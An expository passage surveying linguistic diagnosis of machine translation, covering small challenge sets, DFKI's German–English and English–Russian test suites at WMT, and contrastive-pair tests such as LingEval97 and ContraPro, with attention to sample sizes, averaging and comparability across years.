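Their biggest category, which was new, had 199 sentences on 28 grammatical words and phrases. One was *en*, which is translated as *on* in "on weekdays" and *while* in "while working", but has no equivalent word in "a silk scarf". In January 2018 DeepL got 81.4% of these sentences right and Google 66.3%. A 15-point gap is meaningful with that many sentences, but scores in the small categories vary a lot. On three sentences with *voilà* and a length of time, Google went from two right to none in a little over three months.

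### How much three sentences can show

Of the 26 categories in the 2017 set, 15 have exactly three sentences. Suppose a system would succeed on a share *p* of all possible sentences with some phenomenon, and the tester picks three at random. The chance that it fails on all three is

(1 − p)³

To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with three failures, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

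p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63

So a system that gets none of the three right could still have a true success rate of up to 63%, at the usual one-sided 95% confidence level. A system with a 50% success rate would fail all three one time in eight. Likewise, a system that gets all three right could have a true success rate as low as 37%, and where the only choice is between singular and plural, random guessing would get all three right one time in eight. To show that a system succeeds less than 10% of the time, the tester would need 29 failures in a row.

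Even this is too generous, because the formula assumes that the three sentences are independent, and in the set they are often near-copies. All three distractor sentences end in "should have alerted us". All three sentences for argument switching use *miss*, so a system that has never learned how *manquer à* works will fail all of them for the same reason. Together they are decent evidence about *miss* but almost none about *like* and *plaire*, which are just as much a case of argument switching.

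An old experiment on a rule-based system shows how misleading similar test sentences can be. In *Some practical experience with the use of test suites*, Heid and Hildenbrand (1991) followed King and Falkedal's principles to test SYSTRAN from French into German. They wrote a plain sentence for each of about 850 verbs, then varied the tense or put the sentence inside a longer one. For "Cette méthode se prête à ce problème" ("This method is suited to this problem"), SYSTRAN used *sich leihen*, the verb for lending money. It made the same mistake in the future tense, after "the boss says that", and in two sentences with a relative clause beginning with *qui*. A tester who stopped there would have seen five failures out of five and probably reported that the dictionary lacked the right meaning.

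But the system translated the sixth variant, "I know the boss whose method is suited to this problem", with the correct verb, *sich eignen*. Heid and Hildenbrand concluded that the meaning was in the dictionary, and that some interaction with the grammar rules kept the system from using it in the other sentences. A neural model has no dictionary entries, but failing on five similar sentences would likewise not prove that it lacks the knowledge.

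The incomplete generalisations in the 2017 study need the same caution. The supposed gap in the second person rests on one sentence, "You brushed your teeth". Google's system may have had trouble with the second person in general, or only with this sentence. A few more examples, such as "You washed your hands" and "You broke your leg", would have helped to decide.

Results from larger groups of sentences are more reliable. Across the five agreement categories, the in-house neural system got 21 of 26 sentences right, and the phrase-based system trained on the same text got 4. Over the whole set, by majority judgment, the neural system was right and the phrase-based one wrong on 30 sentences, while the reverse was true of only 8. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, even if some of the sentences are near-copies. The set is therefore good enough to rank these systems, but a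 score for a single category only suggests what to test with more sentences. Later test suites, some with hundreds of items or more, are partly an answer to this problem.

### Errors outside the tested spot

Because the judges answer only one question, a bad translation can pass. "John believes Bill to be dishonest" tests whether the system builds the right kind of clause. The in-house neural system did, but it translated "Bill" as "le projet de loi", a bill before parliament, probably because the researchers had lowercased all the training text. For "The man your sister hates is evil", the judges had to check whether the French contained a relative pronoun, which English leaves out here. The same system wrote "L'homme que ta soeur est le mal est le mal", roughly "The man that your sister is evil is evil", which passed because it contains the pronoun *que*.

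Isabelle and colleagues knew about this. They reply that short sentences leave less room for other faults, and that their method supplements judgments of whole translations but can't replace them. A diagnosis should ignore unrelated mistakes, such as the confusion over Bill, which has no bearing on whether the system can build the clause. But in the sentence about the sister, the relative clause itself is nonsense, so it is hard to credit the system with mastering relative clauses. A tester could set such cases aside.

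### Translations that sidestep the test

A system may also avoid the phenomenon. Way (1991) warned in *Developer-Oriented Evaluation of MT Systems* that a sentence meant to elicit a particular construction may instead produce "some unforeseen paraphrase". Isabelle and colleagues told the judges to answer "not applicable" when a translation didn't contain the phenomenon, even if it was correct.

The judges were told to abstain when a translation avoided the phenomenon being tested, but they didn't always do so. "She had a lot of money but he did not have any" was meant to test the French pronoun *en*. The neural system repeated the noun instead ("il n'a pas eu d'argent") and passed. "Clean the metal filter" was meant to test the choice of preposition, as in "filtre en métal". Google's system passed with an adjective, "filtre métallique", which needs no preposition. Abstaining could also distort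 the scores for individual categories, because any output without at least two "yes" votes counted as a failure. If two judges had abstained on a good paraphrase, it would have been counted as an error.

In Ahrenberg's pilot, the sentence "Only two of the players seemed to be ready" was supposed to test whether the Swedish adjective agrees with its noun. The system chose *redo*, which is correct but never changes form. Ahrenberg answered "not applicable", and the other four judges said "yes". Ahrenberg's answer is more useful, because the translation gives no information about agreement. It is better to leave such an item out of the count and write another sentence, perhaps with a noun or adjective that makes the system choose between inflected forms.

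### Who decides what is hard

A system's overall score on a challenge set depends on which sentences the set contains. Isabelle and colleagues chose theirs partly from long experience with the weaknesses of phrase-based systems, and they favoured problems that show up in French word endings. A set aimed at the weaknesses of phrase-based systems will tend to make neural systems look better than they are. They reply that neither feature is essential to the method, and that they expected the sentences to change as neural systems improved. They add that predicting how a system will do on new material still requires testing it on randomly chosen real text.

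The mix of sentences is also arbitrary. Twelve of the 108 test subjects joined by *and*, and only three test the middle voice. This makes little difference here, because the ranking stays the same and the gaps stay about the same when all 26 categories are weighted equally. The phrase-based system then scores 27%, the in-house neural system 47% and Google's 64%.

None of these percentages tells a user how often a system will go wrong on a newspaper article or a contract. For that, one has to know how common each phenomenon is in the texts concerned. Balkan wanted test suites to include such frequencies, and by Ahrenberg's account King and Falkedal had already argued that testers should base their choice of sentences on real texts. This would also help against the complaint that the examples are contrived. (Few people will ever need to translate "guitared his way".)

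Frequencies can't make up for phenomena that the challenge set's writers never thought of. Isabelle and colleagues hoped that software might one day find candidates for the set automatically, for example by looking for training sentences whose human translation the system can't reproduce.

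## Test suites: tracking many phenomena over the years

Three sentences about *miss* can't establish much, but a linguist who judges every translation by hand is unlikely to write hundreds. A test suite has many more sentences for each phenomenon, and stored rules mark most of the translations automatically. This makes it practical to test dozens of systems and to repeat the test every year.

The best-known suite comes from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). *A Linguistically Motivated Test Suite to Semi-Automatically Evaluate German–English Machine Translation Output* (Macketanz, Avramidis and colleagues, 2022) describes its German–English and English–German halves, each with about 5,000 sentences. The sentences fall into 13 or 14 categories, such as negation or verb tense, which are divided into more than 100 phenomena. DFKI aimed for at least 20 sentences per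 phenomenon.

### One sentence from source to verdict

The German word *Novelle* looks like English *novel* but means a novella or short story. Such misleading pairs are called false friends. To test this one, Macketanz and colleagues wrote the sentence "Er las gerne Novellen" ("He liked to read novellas"), which has no other obvious difficulty.

1. They ran the sentence through a few easily available systems. One wrote "novellas" and another "novels".
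2. From these outputs they wrote two search patterns. A translation containing *novellas* passes, and one containing *novels* fails.
3. They collected translations from more systems and applied the patterns. "He liked reading novellas" passed, because the pattern ignores the rest of the sentence. Neither pattern matched "He liked to read short stories" or "He liked to read a novel".
4. A linguist looked at those two, passed the first and failed the second, then added *short stories* to the pattern for correct answers.

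The next time a system writes "short stories", the computer can mark it correct without human help. DFKI also stores whole translations along with their verdicts. As the rules accumulated, the share of German–English outputs that a person had to judge fell from 10–45% in 2018, depending on the system, to about 6% in 2021.

The newer language directions needed far more manual work. For English–German, where DFKI had hardly any rules at first, linguists had to check about 85% of the outputs in 2021. In 2024 the share was about 25%, and it was 47% for English–Russian, which DFKI had added only in 2022 (Manakhimova, Macketanz and colleagues, 2024, *Investigating the Linguistic Performance of Large Language Models in Machine Translation*). New sentences added to the work that year, as did language models, some of which were wordier and more inventive than earlier systems. Mistral, for example,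 sometimes offered several translations with explanations. Three linguists spent about 160 hours on the manual checks.

### Two kinds of average

The pass rate for a phenomenon is the number of correct translations divided by the number of sentences. There are two common ways to combine the pass rates into one score:

micro-average = all correct translations / all sentences

macro-average = sum of the category pass rates / number of categories

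The choice between micro-average and macro-average matters in the German–English suite. Of the 5,051 sentences that DFKI used to compare four years of systems, 4,070 test verb tense, aspect or mood and only 17 test negation. One more correct negation sentence raises the macro-average by 0.42 percentage points, compared with less than 0.002 for one more correct verb sentence. So the micro-average mostly measures performance on verbs, and a handful of sentences can shift the macro-average. Between 2020 and 2021, the best system's micro-average fell from 86.5% to 85.9%, while its macro-average rose from 88.9% to 90.5%. For diagnosis, the separate pass rates are more useful than either average.

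### The test suite track at WMT

The WMT conference has had a track for test suites since 2018. According to the call for participation for the 2026 edition (WMT, 2026), suite developers sent in their source sentences in early June. The organisers added these to the general test set, the participating teams translated everything, and in July the organisers returned the translations to the developers, who judged them by whatever method they liked. The track gives developers an easy way to get translations from dozens of systems.

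Three rules were new in 2026. Authors could attach their own prompt to each source text. They could submit any language pair, although participating teams could skip pairs outside the general task. They could also use language models to write, extend and evaluate a suite, if their paper described this clearly and the results were not biased.

*M-GATE* (2026), a separate benchmark, divides the labour in this way. Two language models, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, drafted English sentences aimed at particular phenomena, and experts reviewed and rewrote them. The same 100 sentences are used for all 29 target languages. This saves a lot of work, but a model may mostly propose difficulties that textbooks already describe, and it's hard to know whether sentences drafted by Claude are unusually easy for Claude. Using the same sentences for every language is also a drawback, because divergences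 depend on the language pair.

Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists eight test suite papers in the October 2026 programme. Several cover familiar topics: multiword expressions, syntactic divergences between English and Icelandic, Korean word forms, and gender in the names of occupations. Another covers overgeneration, hallucination, and refusal to translate, a fault that dedicated translation models never had.

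### Comparing one year with another

DFKI repeats its test, but comparing the scores reported each year can misrepresent progress. The first row below shows the best average reported each year for German–English. For the other two rows, Macketanz and colleagues later compared each year's best system (by macro-average) on the same 5,051 sentences.

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
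| Best average reported that year (%) | 86.0 | 83.6 | 85.4 | 88.3 |
| Same sentences, micro-average (%) | 76.1 | 81.9 | 86.5 | 85.9 |
| Same sentences, macro-average (%) | 81.9 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 90.5 |

When systems are compared on the same sentences, most of the improvement had already happened by 2021, although the yearly figures in the first row show no progress until then. Those figures are misleading because each covers a different selection of sentences. If the linguists ran out of time before judging one system's translation of a sentence, they dropped that sentence for every system.

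The average score depends just as much on which systems are included. For English–Russian, the mean of the systems' micro-averages rose from 80.1% in 2024 to 89.9% in 2025. But the 2024 figure covers 18 systems, one of which scored only 50%, while the 2025 figure covers ten of the strongest out of 42. For *Fine-Grained Evaluation of English-Russian MT in 2025*, Manakhimova, Kunilovskaya and colleagues (2025) also removed questionable sentences and made the rules stricter, and the number of sentences in the comparison fell from 994 to 465. Picking strong systems raises the average, stricter rules lower it, and removing sentences could do either. Measuring progress would require applying one set of rules to both years' translations of the same sentences.

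Evaluators now also have to hold prompts constant. If a language model does better on idioms in 2027 with a different instruction, the improvement may come from the instruction rather than from a change in the model.

However, a suite has to change over time. WMT publishes every source sentence that authors submit, so later systems may train on them. DFKI had released only half of its German–English suite, with the rules, to keep the other half usable as a test. Sentences also become too easy. Macketanz and colleagues already worried about this in 2022, when systems averaged around 90%. *North Small Translate* describes WMT24++, a test set that grew out of the 2024 conference, as mostly "solved" and much easier than the 2026 one. A reasonable compromise would be to keep a fixed core of secret sentences and report the scores on new ones separately.

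### Failures that have become rarer

The best evidence of improvement is the German–English comparison on identical sentences. From 2018 to 2021, the best system's pass rate rose from 75% to 98% on punctuation, from 74% to 88% on multiword expressions, from 75% to 86% on false friends, and from 75% to 85% on verb tense, aspect and mood.

Translations of individual sentences did not improve so steadily. For "Dieser Autor schreibt hauptsächlich Novellen" ("This author mainly writes novellas"), the University of Edinburgh's 2018 system left *Novellen* in German. Its 2019 and 2020 systems correctly translated the word as "novellas", but its 2021 system translated it as "novels". The 2021 system was also the first of the four to translate *lieblicher Wein* as "sweet wine". One earlier system had produced "adorable wine" and the other two "lovely wine". A tester with only the *Novellen* sentence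 would have concluded that the system was getting worse.

After 2021 the evidence is weaker because the languages, sentences and systems all changed, but some of the old failures are now rare in strong systems. In 2017 Isabelle and colleagues' in-house neural system failed on all six sentences with stranded prepositions. In 2025 all ten English–Russian systems translated all three such sentences correctly. They also averaged 88% on the mediopassive, though on only six sentences. The mediopassive is related to the middle voice, which every system failed on in 2017.

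Translation of idioms has improved too, though accuracy depends heavily on the language. In 2021 the English–German systems averaged 14.6% on idioms, against 94.8% on the suite as a whole. The ten English–Russian systems of 2025 averaged 84% on 13 idioms. But in a test of Luxembourgish–English translation, GPT-5 translated only 10 of 19 idioms correctly.

### Failures that persist

Russian usually puts the most important information at the end of a sentence, but systems often keep the English word order. One of the 2025 sentences contains the clause "it was not war that completely ravaged East Asian states in 1997". A good Russian translation moves the word for *war* to the end. Weaker ones keep it in the first half, as in English, which is grammatical but reads like a translation.

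Fixed phrases cause similar trouble. "Sponsor the legislation" means to introduce a bill, but many systems used *спонсор*, which rarely has this sense in Russian. In 2024 one system translated *page-turner* by joining the Russian words for *page* and *turner*.

Verbal aspect is also still difficult. In "The teacher handed out worksheets, but I didn't get one", the first verb should be perfective, which presents the handing out as completed. Some systems used the imperfective, which presents it as still in progress, and then continued with a perfective verb.

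Semantic roles had the lowest pass rate in 2025, at 50% on 11 sentences. English readily allows subjects that don't perform the action (a tent can "sleep four"), while many other languages are stricter. Semantic roles were also among the weakest phenomena in 2024, for both German and Russian.

A system that translates word for word may still be able to restructure a sentence. In 2025, Manakhimova and colleagues noticed that the same systems could be very creative when Russian had no parallel structure, but translated almost literally when a literal version was possible.

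### What a low pass rate measures

"Stripping" is a kind of ellipsis, as in "John can play the guitar, and Mary too". In 2024 it was one of the phenomena on which many language models did badly in English–German. German has no comma before *und* here, and a translation failed even if this comma was its only flaw. Manakhimova and colleagues call the comma a very common error. Much of the low score for stripping may therefore come from punctuation, and the models may handle the ellipsis itself correctly.

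In the same year, Mistral returned no translation for 3,624 of the English–German sentences. DFKI had to count these as wrong, so Mistral seemed to fail at everything from idioms to relative clauses. On the sentences it did translate, its macro-average was 85.9%.

Small samples are a problem here too. The 2025 study reports that GPT-4.1 and Claude-4 are weak in "verb semantics", meaning verbs such as *bawl* that express the manner of an action. Both scored 71.4%, but the category has only seven sentences, so each model got two wrong. Some phenomena have only one or two sentences. Two of the leading systems, Wenyiil and Algharb, also have identical pass rates on every phenomenon, which is odd because human judges could tell them apart on the general test set. Either the two systems behave almost identically on short sentences or something went wrong with the data.

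The meaning of a "fail" also changed in 2025. The original suite ignored errors outside the tested spot. Under the stricter English–Russian rules, translations had to meet the standard expected in university courses for translators, and the linguists rejected grammatical translations that followed the English too closely. This standard is sensible for strong systems, but it makes the suite less useful for diagnosis, because a failure on a sentence that tests participles may now have nothing to do with the participle.

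Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Grammatical Features Impact Machine Translation*, built a Chinese–English suite from 7,848 real sentences in a collection of translated texts covering seven domains. A program labelled the sentences for 43 grammatical features, such as classifiers, passives and the *ba* construction, which puts the object before the verb. Two native speakers then removed wrong labels. Song and colleagues scored eight systems with automatic metrics rather than pass-fail rules. On the average of the two metrics they trusted most, Google Translate and GPT-4o tied for first with 92.4, and Qwen-turbo came last with 87.3.

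Using real sentences avoids the complaint that the examples are contrived, but an automatic metric scores the whole sentence. If sentences with *ba* score badly, the errors may be elsewhere in the sentence. Domain can also confound the scores. Of the 305 sentences with relative constructions, 182 come from laws and academic theses, the two domains on which systems scored lowest. A low average for relative constructions might only mean that legal and academic Chinese is hard to translate.

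### What fine-tuning changed in Luxembourgish

A suite is more informative when it compares two versions of one model. Rehlinger (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Linguistic Evaluation of Low-Resource Luxembourgish–English MT*, did this for Luxembourgish, which has about 320,000 speakers, is closely related to German and has many French loanwords. Many of the 896 test sentences are DFKI's German ones, translated into Luxembourgish. Rehlinger tested Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter model with downloadable weights, before and after fine-tuning it on Luxembourgish translations to produce LuxMT, and added GPT-5 for comparison. Unlike in the 2025 English–Russian study, Rehlinger went back to judging only the tested phenomenon, so that mistakes of one type would not lower the score for another.

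| Pass rate (%) | Gemma 3 | LuxMT | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 896 sentences | 57.3 | 65.3 | 80.6 |
| Verb tense, aspect, mood (354) | 58.8 | 73.7 | 91.8 |
| False friends (34) | 52.9 | 52.9 | 76.5 |
| Idioms (19) | 15.8 | 5.3 | 52.6 |
| Proper names and places (100) | 20.0 | 22.0 | 12.0 |

Rehlinger concludes that fine-tuning Gemma 3 to create LuxMT taught the model mostly grammar and little vocabulary. For example, "D'Lena schreift e Bréif an den Tom eng E-Mail" means that Lena writes a letter and Tom writes an email. Gemma 3 mistranslated it as Lena writing to Tom, while LuxMT translated it correctly. But LuxMT translated "Chill deng Nippelen!", an idiom for "Calm down!", literally as "Chill your nipples!", where Gemma 3 had correctly used "Cool your jets!"

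The gain in verbs is solid because it rests on 354 sentences, while the loss in idioms amounts to two sentences. The training data may explain the pattern, since it came from news articles and parliamentary debates, which contain plenty of tenses and subordinate clauses but probably few idioms. Google Translate produced the translations in about 20,000 of the 22,500 Luxembourgish–English pairs. The result reflects what the model learned from this particular material, and it might have learned more words from a different collection.

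Place names distort the totals. Luxembourgish towns often have a second, French-based name that English uses, so *Märel* should become *Merl*. GPT-5 left the name unchanged, Gemma 3 replaced it with a different town's, and only LuxMT got it right. Without the 100 sentences on names, GPT-5's micro-average rises from 81% to 89%.

GPT-5 also translated *Schneekert* inconsistently. The word means someone with a sweet tooth and comes from *schneeken*, "to snack". GPT-5 translated one sentence as "Mr. Schneekert likes to snack", but correctly wrote "that sweet tooth" in another about ordering two desserts, where the context may have helped. Like SYSTRAN with *sich eignen* in 1991, it could produce the right translation but didn't always do so.

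### Where suite rankings and general rankings disagree

A system can do better on a test suite than on ordinary texts, or the reverse. In 2024 Unbabel-Tower70B led the automatic ranking of the general task for both German and Russian. On DFKI's English–German suite it fell behind several other systems, partly because of rare tenses such as the one in "I will have been baking Tim a cake". Few users need that tense, so the general ranking was arguably the better guide for them.

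The 2025 comparison is more informative because human judges produced the general ranking. Here are five of the ten English–Russian systems. Systems share first place on the suite if they were not significantly worse than the best one.

| System | Suite micro-average (%) | Suite rank | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 91.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Algharb | 93.1 | 1 | 5 |
| Yandex | 93.1 | 1 | 8 |
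| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 89.7 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.5 | 5 | 3 |

Yandex did better than any other system on multiword expressions, yet human judges ranked it eighth. The most likely reason is that nearly every suite item is a single sentence, while the segments in the general test averaged about 95 words or more and belonged to longer documents. A system may produce the right idiom and verb form in isolated sentences but translate a conversation incoherently or write stiffly over several paragraphs.

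DFKI's test suite was one of six at WMT in 2025, and Kocmi and colleagues compared the suites' rankings of systems. For English–Icelandic, human judges ranked GPT-4.1 joint second, but it came tenth on legal terminology. In a suite of 1,000 product reviews written in the first person, most systems preferred masculine forms for the writer in Russian and Serbian. Seven systems per language were balanced overall, but they still leaned towards one gender or the other depending on the product.

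Some disagreements probably come more from the scoring than from the translations. On informal posts from the website Reddit, Shy-hunyuan-MT came first for Russian and Gemini-2.5-Pro thirteenth. That suite's scores came from an automatic metric, which was found to sometimes reward a system for copying a word like "mooooorreeee" into the translation. Shy-hunyuan-MT also topped the general task's automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human judges rated it considerably lower. Kocmi and colleagues warn that some teams use such metrics to train their systems, which inflates their scores. They also advise caution with the side-by-side rankings, because the suites differ in size and method and the ranks don't always allow for chance.

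## Contrastive pairs: asking which translation a model prefers

Test suites still need a person or a stored rule to judge each new translation. With contrastive pairs, the tester supplies two translations in advance, a correct one, usually by a human, and a copy with one deliberate error. The tester then checks which of the two the model "prefers", meaning only that the model assigns it a higher probability.

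### The test

For a source sentence S, a correct translation T and a corrupted copy T′, the model's decision is correct if

P(T | S) > P(T′ | S)

accuracy = correct decisions / all decisions

Random guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. Some sets have several corrupted copies of each translation, and the correct translation must then score higher than all of them.

Take "The keys to the cabinet worked" and the French pair "Les clés de l'armoire fonctionnaient" (plural, correct) and "Les clés de l'armoire fonctionnait" (singular, wrong). With made-up token probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

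| | Les | clés | de | l' | armoire | verb | . | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.0181 |
| Corrupted | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.0060 |

The correct sentence is three times as probable, so the model passes. The words before the verb are the same in both sentences, so their probabilities cancel out. The model would also pass if it gave the correct verb a probability of 0.03 and the wrong one 0.01, because the test only checks which is higher.

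The two sentences should differ as little as possible. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) argues that a sentence's probability depends both on how likely its message is and on whether it is grammatical, so a comparison isolates the grammar only if the messages are closely matched. Length matters too, because every extra token makes the product smaller. When scoring translations, testers therefore often use the average log probability per token:

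score(T | S) = (1/m) × [log P(y₁ | S) + … + log P(yₘ | y₁ … yₘ₋₁, S)]

where m is the number of tokens in T.

Contrastive pairs require access to the model's scores, which makes them a borderline case of output-only diagnosis and rules out many commercial systems. The method also doesn't suit phrase-based systems, because they often cannot build the human translation from their stored phrases.

### Characters against subwords

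Sennrich (2016), in *How Grammatical is Character-level Neural Machine Translation?*, introduced the method to translation to test whether new systems that produced their output letter by letter, instead of in subwords, were still coherent. Their developers had argued that they were, since BLEU on long sentences hardly changed. But a BLEU score can't show whether verbs agree with distant subjects.

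Sennrich took 22,191 English–German sentence pairs from WMT news tests and wrote rules to corrupt the German automatically. The rules changed a verb from singular to plural, gave an article the wrong gender, replaced the particle of a separable verb, added or removed a negation, or swapped two letters in a name that the training data didn't contain. This produced about 97,000 pairs, which Sennrich called LingEval97. Three of the systems differed mainly in their units of text:

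| Accuracy (%) | Subwords throughout | Subwords in, characters out | Characters throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, adjacent words | 95.2 | 94.0 | 94.5 |
| Subject-verb agreement, over 15 words apart | 90.7 | 85.2 | 82.3 |
| Separable verb particles | 91.1 | 88.0 | 86.7 |
| Deleted negation | 91.5 | 88.4 | 89.3 |
| Unseen names | 96.1 | 98.6 | 98.3 |

The three systems had BLEU scores within a point of each other on the 2016 news test (26.7, 26.0 and 26.2). But when more than 15 words separated the subject from the verb, the purely character-based system preferred the wrong verb almost twice as often as the subword system. The character-based system was better at copying unfamiliar names, which makes sense because it writes them one character at a time.

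### Agreement and word senses in three kinds of network

Two years later, recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word, had two competitors. Convolutional networks combine neighbouring words in small windows, layer by layer. Transformers connect every word directly to every other. Supporters of the two newer designs argued that their shorter paths between words make distant words easier to link.

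Tang, Müller and colleagues (2018) tested this argument in *Why Self-Attention?* on the LingEval97 agreement pairs whose subject and verb are more than ten words apart. They also used ContraWSD, a set of about 7,200 ambiguous German nouns in context. For example, *Schlange* can mean a snake or a queue, and if the correct English translation is "line", the corrupted copies have "snake" or "serpent". After publication they retrained the networks with more closely matched designs, so the table has two results for each test.

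| Accuracy (%) | Recurrent | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant agreement, original | 95.1 | 84.9 | 97.1 |
| Distant agreement, matched designs | 96.9 | 85.0 | 96.6 |
| Word senses, original | 84.0 | 82.3 | 90.3 |
| Word senses, matched designs | 88.1 | 87.2 | 89.1 |

The results went against the argument about short connections. The convolutional network did far worse than the recurrent network on distant agreement, even though its BLEU score was marginally higher. The Transformer did no better than the recurrent network once their designs matched.

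Tang and colleagues concluded instead that Transformers are especially good at choosing word senses, and said the reruns confirmed this. The Transformer stayed ahead, but its lead over the recurrent network shrank from 6.3 points to 1.0. Most of the original lead therefore came from other design features, such as the number of attention layers, which the researchers could also add to a recurrent network.

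### Pronouns that depend on an earlier sentence

*A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation* (Müller, Rios and colleagues, 2018) uses contrastive pairs to test pronoun translation, which can depend on context from other sentences. English *it* becomes *er*, *sie* or *es* in German, depending on the gender of its antecedent, the noun it refers to. In "It could get tangled in your hair", *it* should be translated as *sie* if it refers to a bat, because *Fledermaus* is feminine.

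The ContraPro test set has 12,000 examples from film subtitles, 4,000 for each of the pronouns *er*, *sie* and *es*. Each correct translation is paired with two copies that use the other pronouns, so random guessing would score 33%. A recurrent system that translated each sentence without context scored 44%, with 85% on *es* but only 31% on *sie* and 17% on *er*. The best system, which also used the previous sentence in both languages, scored 60%, but its BLEU score on the 2018 news test was only 0.4 points higher than that of the system without context.

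In the results by distance, the last column is the share of examples where *es* is correct, which is also the score of a system that always chooses *es*.

| Sentences back to the antecedent | One sentence at a time (%) | Best system with context (%) | Always *es* (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same sentence) | 57 | 65 | 36 |
| 1 | 38 | 58 | 27 |
| 2 | 47 | 55 | 42 |
| 3 | 52 | 55 | 48 |
| more than 3 | 67 | 75 | 75 |

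Both systems seem to do best when the antecedent is furthest away and outside the context that either receives. Müller and colleagues explain that *es* is correct more often at long distances, and that systems default to *es* when they lack evidence. At more than three sentences, the best system did no better than the "always *es*" rule, but the improvement at a distance of one sentence is real.

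The best system also beat the rule when the noun was two sentences back, although its input included only one previous sentence. That sentence often contains another pronoun for the same noun. In "What's with the door? It won't open. Is it locked?", the translation of the middle sentence already has *sie*, so the system can copy the gender without having "door" in its input.

### Preferring a translation and producing it

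These studies all say something about what systems prefer, and a user only cares what they write. The central objection to contrastive pairs is that one doesn't follow from the other:

1. The test compares only the sentences that the tester supplies.
2. When a model translates, it writes whatever its own search finds, which is usually another sentence altogether.
3. The probability of each token depends on the tokens before it, so in the test the model scores the verb after someone else's words.
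4. A model may handle agreement differently after words that it would hardly ever choose itself.

So a model that passes may still make the error in its own translations, and a model that fails may never make it.

A model can pass this test and still make the error it checks for. In the made-up example, suppose that after "Les clés de l'armoire" the model also gives a probability of 0.35 to *marchait*, the singular of another verb for "worked". It still gives *fonctionnaient* (0.30) a higher probability than *fonctionnait* (0.10), so it passes. But if it outputs the most probable token, it produces *marchait*, which doesn't agree with the plural subject.

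Sennrich pointed out both possibilities in the original paper and gave examples of failed pairs. In one, the English sentence says that the footballer Robert Lewandowski "had the best opportunities in the first half". The human translator had put the opportunities first, and the character-based system incorrectly preferred the plural verb *hatten*. In its own translation, the system put Lewandowski first and correctly used the singular *hatte*. For a sentence about the Swedish football league, the system preferred the wrong plural and also produced a wrong plural in its own translation.

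The first three premises describe how the models and the test work. Only the fourth needs evidence, because if models behave in much the same way whoever wrote the preceding words, the objection matters little in practice.

### False alarms from human-written sentences

Vamvas and Sennrich tested whether contrastive pairs predict what systems write by using errors that English–German systems almost never make. One was replacing a noun with the vague *Ding* ("thing"). The other was using the genitive after prepositions that require the dative, a mistake German speakers make when they try to sound educated. If the contrastive test predicts what systems write, accuracy on these pairs should be close to 100%. For comparison, they included dropping the negative prefix *un-* and leaving out a clause, two errors that systems do make.

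They tested large Transformers and much smaller distilled models, which had learned from the large models' translations instead of human ones. They also made a second version of each test, using the output of four commercial systems as the correct sentences instead of human translations, and corrupting that output.

| Accuracy (%) | Large, human text | Large, machine text | Distilled, human text | Distilled, machine text |
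|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ding* for a noun | 99.1 | 99.9 | 94.7 | 98.7 |
| Wrong genitive | 95.4 | 99.9 | 91.2 | 99.6 |
| Dropped *un-* | 94.0 | 96.7 | 78.3 | 93.9 |
| Omitted clause | 75.5 | 87.7 | 71.3 | 86.3 |

With human text, the distilled models scored the wrong genitive higher in almost 9% of pairs. A tester with only these scores could wrongly report that the models tend to use pompous grammar in their translations. With machine text, this result nearly disappears.

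One of their examples shows how such a failure happens. In the source sentence, a committee wanted to vote on an appointment. A distilled model gave its own translation an average log score of −0.09, where zero would mean complete certainty. The human translation used less common words for "committee" and "appointment" and scored −3.61. Replacing the translator's word for "appointment" with *Ding* raised the score to −2.34, even though the result was ungrammatical. The model had assigned the translator's word such a low probability that nearly any common noun would have scored better. When the pair was built from a machine translation instead, the correct sentence scored −0.09 and the one with *Ding* scored −1.25.

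Vamvas and Sennrich therefore recommend building pairs from machine-generated text when the aim is to predict what a system will write. They released such a set, DistilLingEval, with eight error types. On its machine-based pairs, a leading system from 2019 scored at least 99.8% on everything except omitted clauses, where it scored 87.1%. (Sentences with and without a clause differ a lot in length, so that figure may depend partly on how the score allows for length.)

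The drawback is that machine translations tend to avoid difficult constructions. The set for genitives shrank from 3,404 examples to 635, in part because the commercial systems often didn't use the relevant prepositions. A human wrote that Judah lost its land *mitsamt dem Tempel* ("together with the temple"), while the machine wrote "and its temple". Vamvas and Sennrich regard this as a desirable bias, since a system that never uses *mitsamt* cannot get its case wrong. That is reasonable for predicting errors, but someone who wants to know whether the model has learned the rule for *mitsamt* still needs the human sentences and has to accept some false alarms.

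### Good choices, bad translations

The opposite mistake, giving a good score to a system that translates badly, may be more serious. *Escaping the sentence-level paradigm in machine translation* (Post and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2023) reports a clear case with ContraPro. It compares two English–German systems with the same network but different training data. One was trained on whole documents of every available type, while the other's documents came only from back-translations, which pair human-written German with machine-translated English.

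Besides the contrastive test, they had each system translate the English for examples whose antecedent was in an earlier sentence, and used a script to check whether the output contained the expected pronoun and none of the wrong ones.

| Accuracy (%) | All documents | Back-translated documents only |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between supplied translations | 76.5 | 77.9 |
| Writing the pronoun freely | 47.8 | 70.5 |
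| Writing it after the human's words | 72.2 | 71.1 |

The two systems' contrastive scores were almost equal, but the second system produced the right pronoun far more often. The first overused *es* and wrote *er* in only 21% of the examples that needed it, compared with 59% for the second.

For the last row, the researchers gave the systems the human translation up to the word before the pronoun and let them continue, and the gap disappeared. This is strong evidence for the fourth premise, because the first system could pick the pronoun well when continuing a human translation, though it often failed when continuing its own.

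The script is crude because it counts a correct translation as an error if the system translates the antecedent with a noun of a different gender or rephrases the sentence to avoid a pronoun. However, this is unlikely to account for the 23-point difference between two systems with the same network.

### What scale and automation are worth

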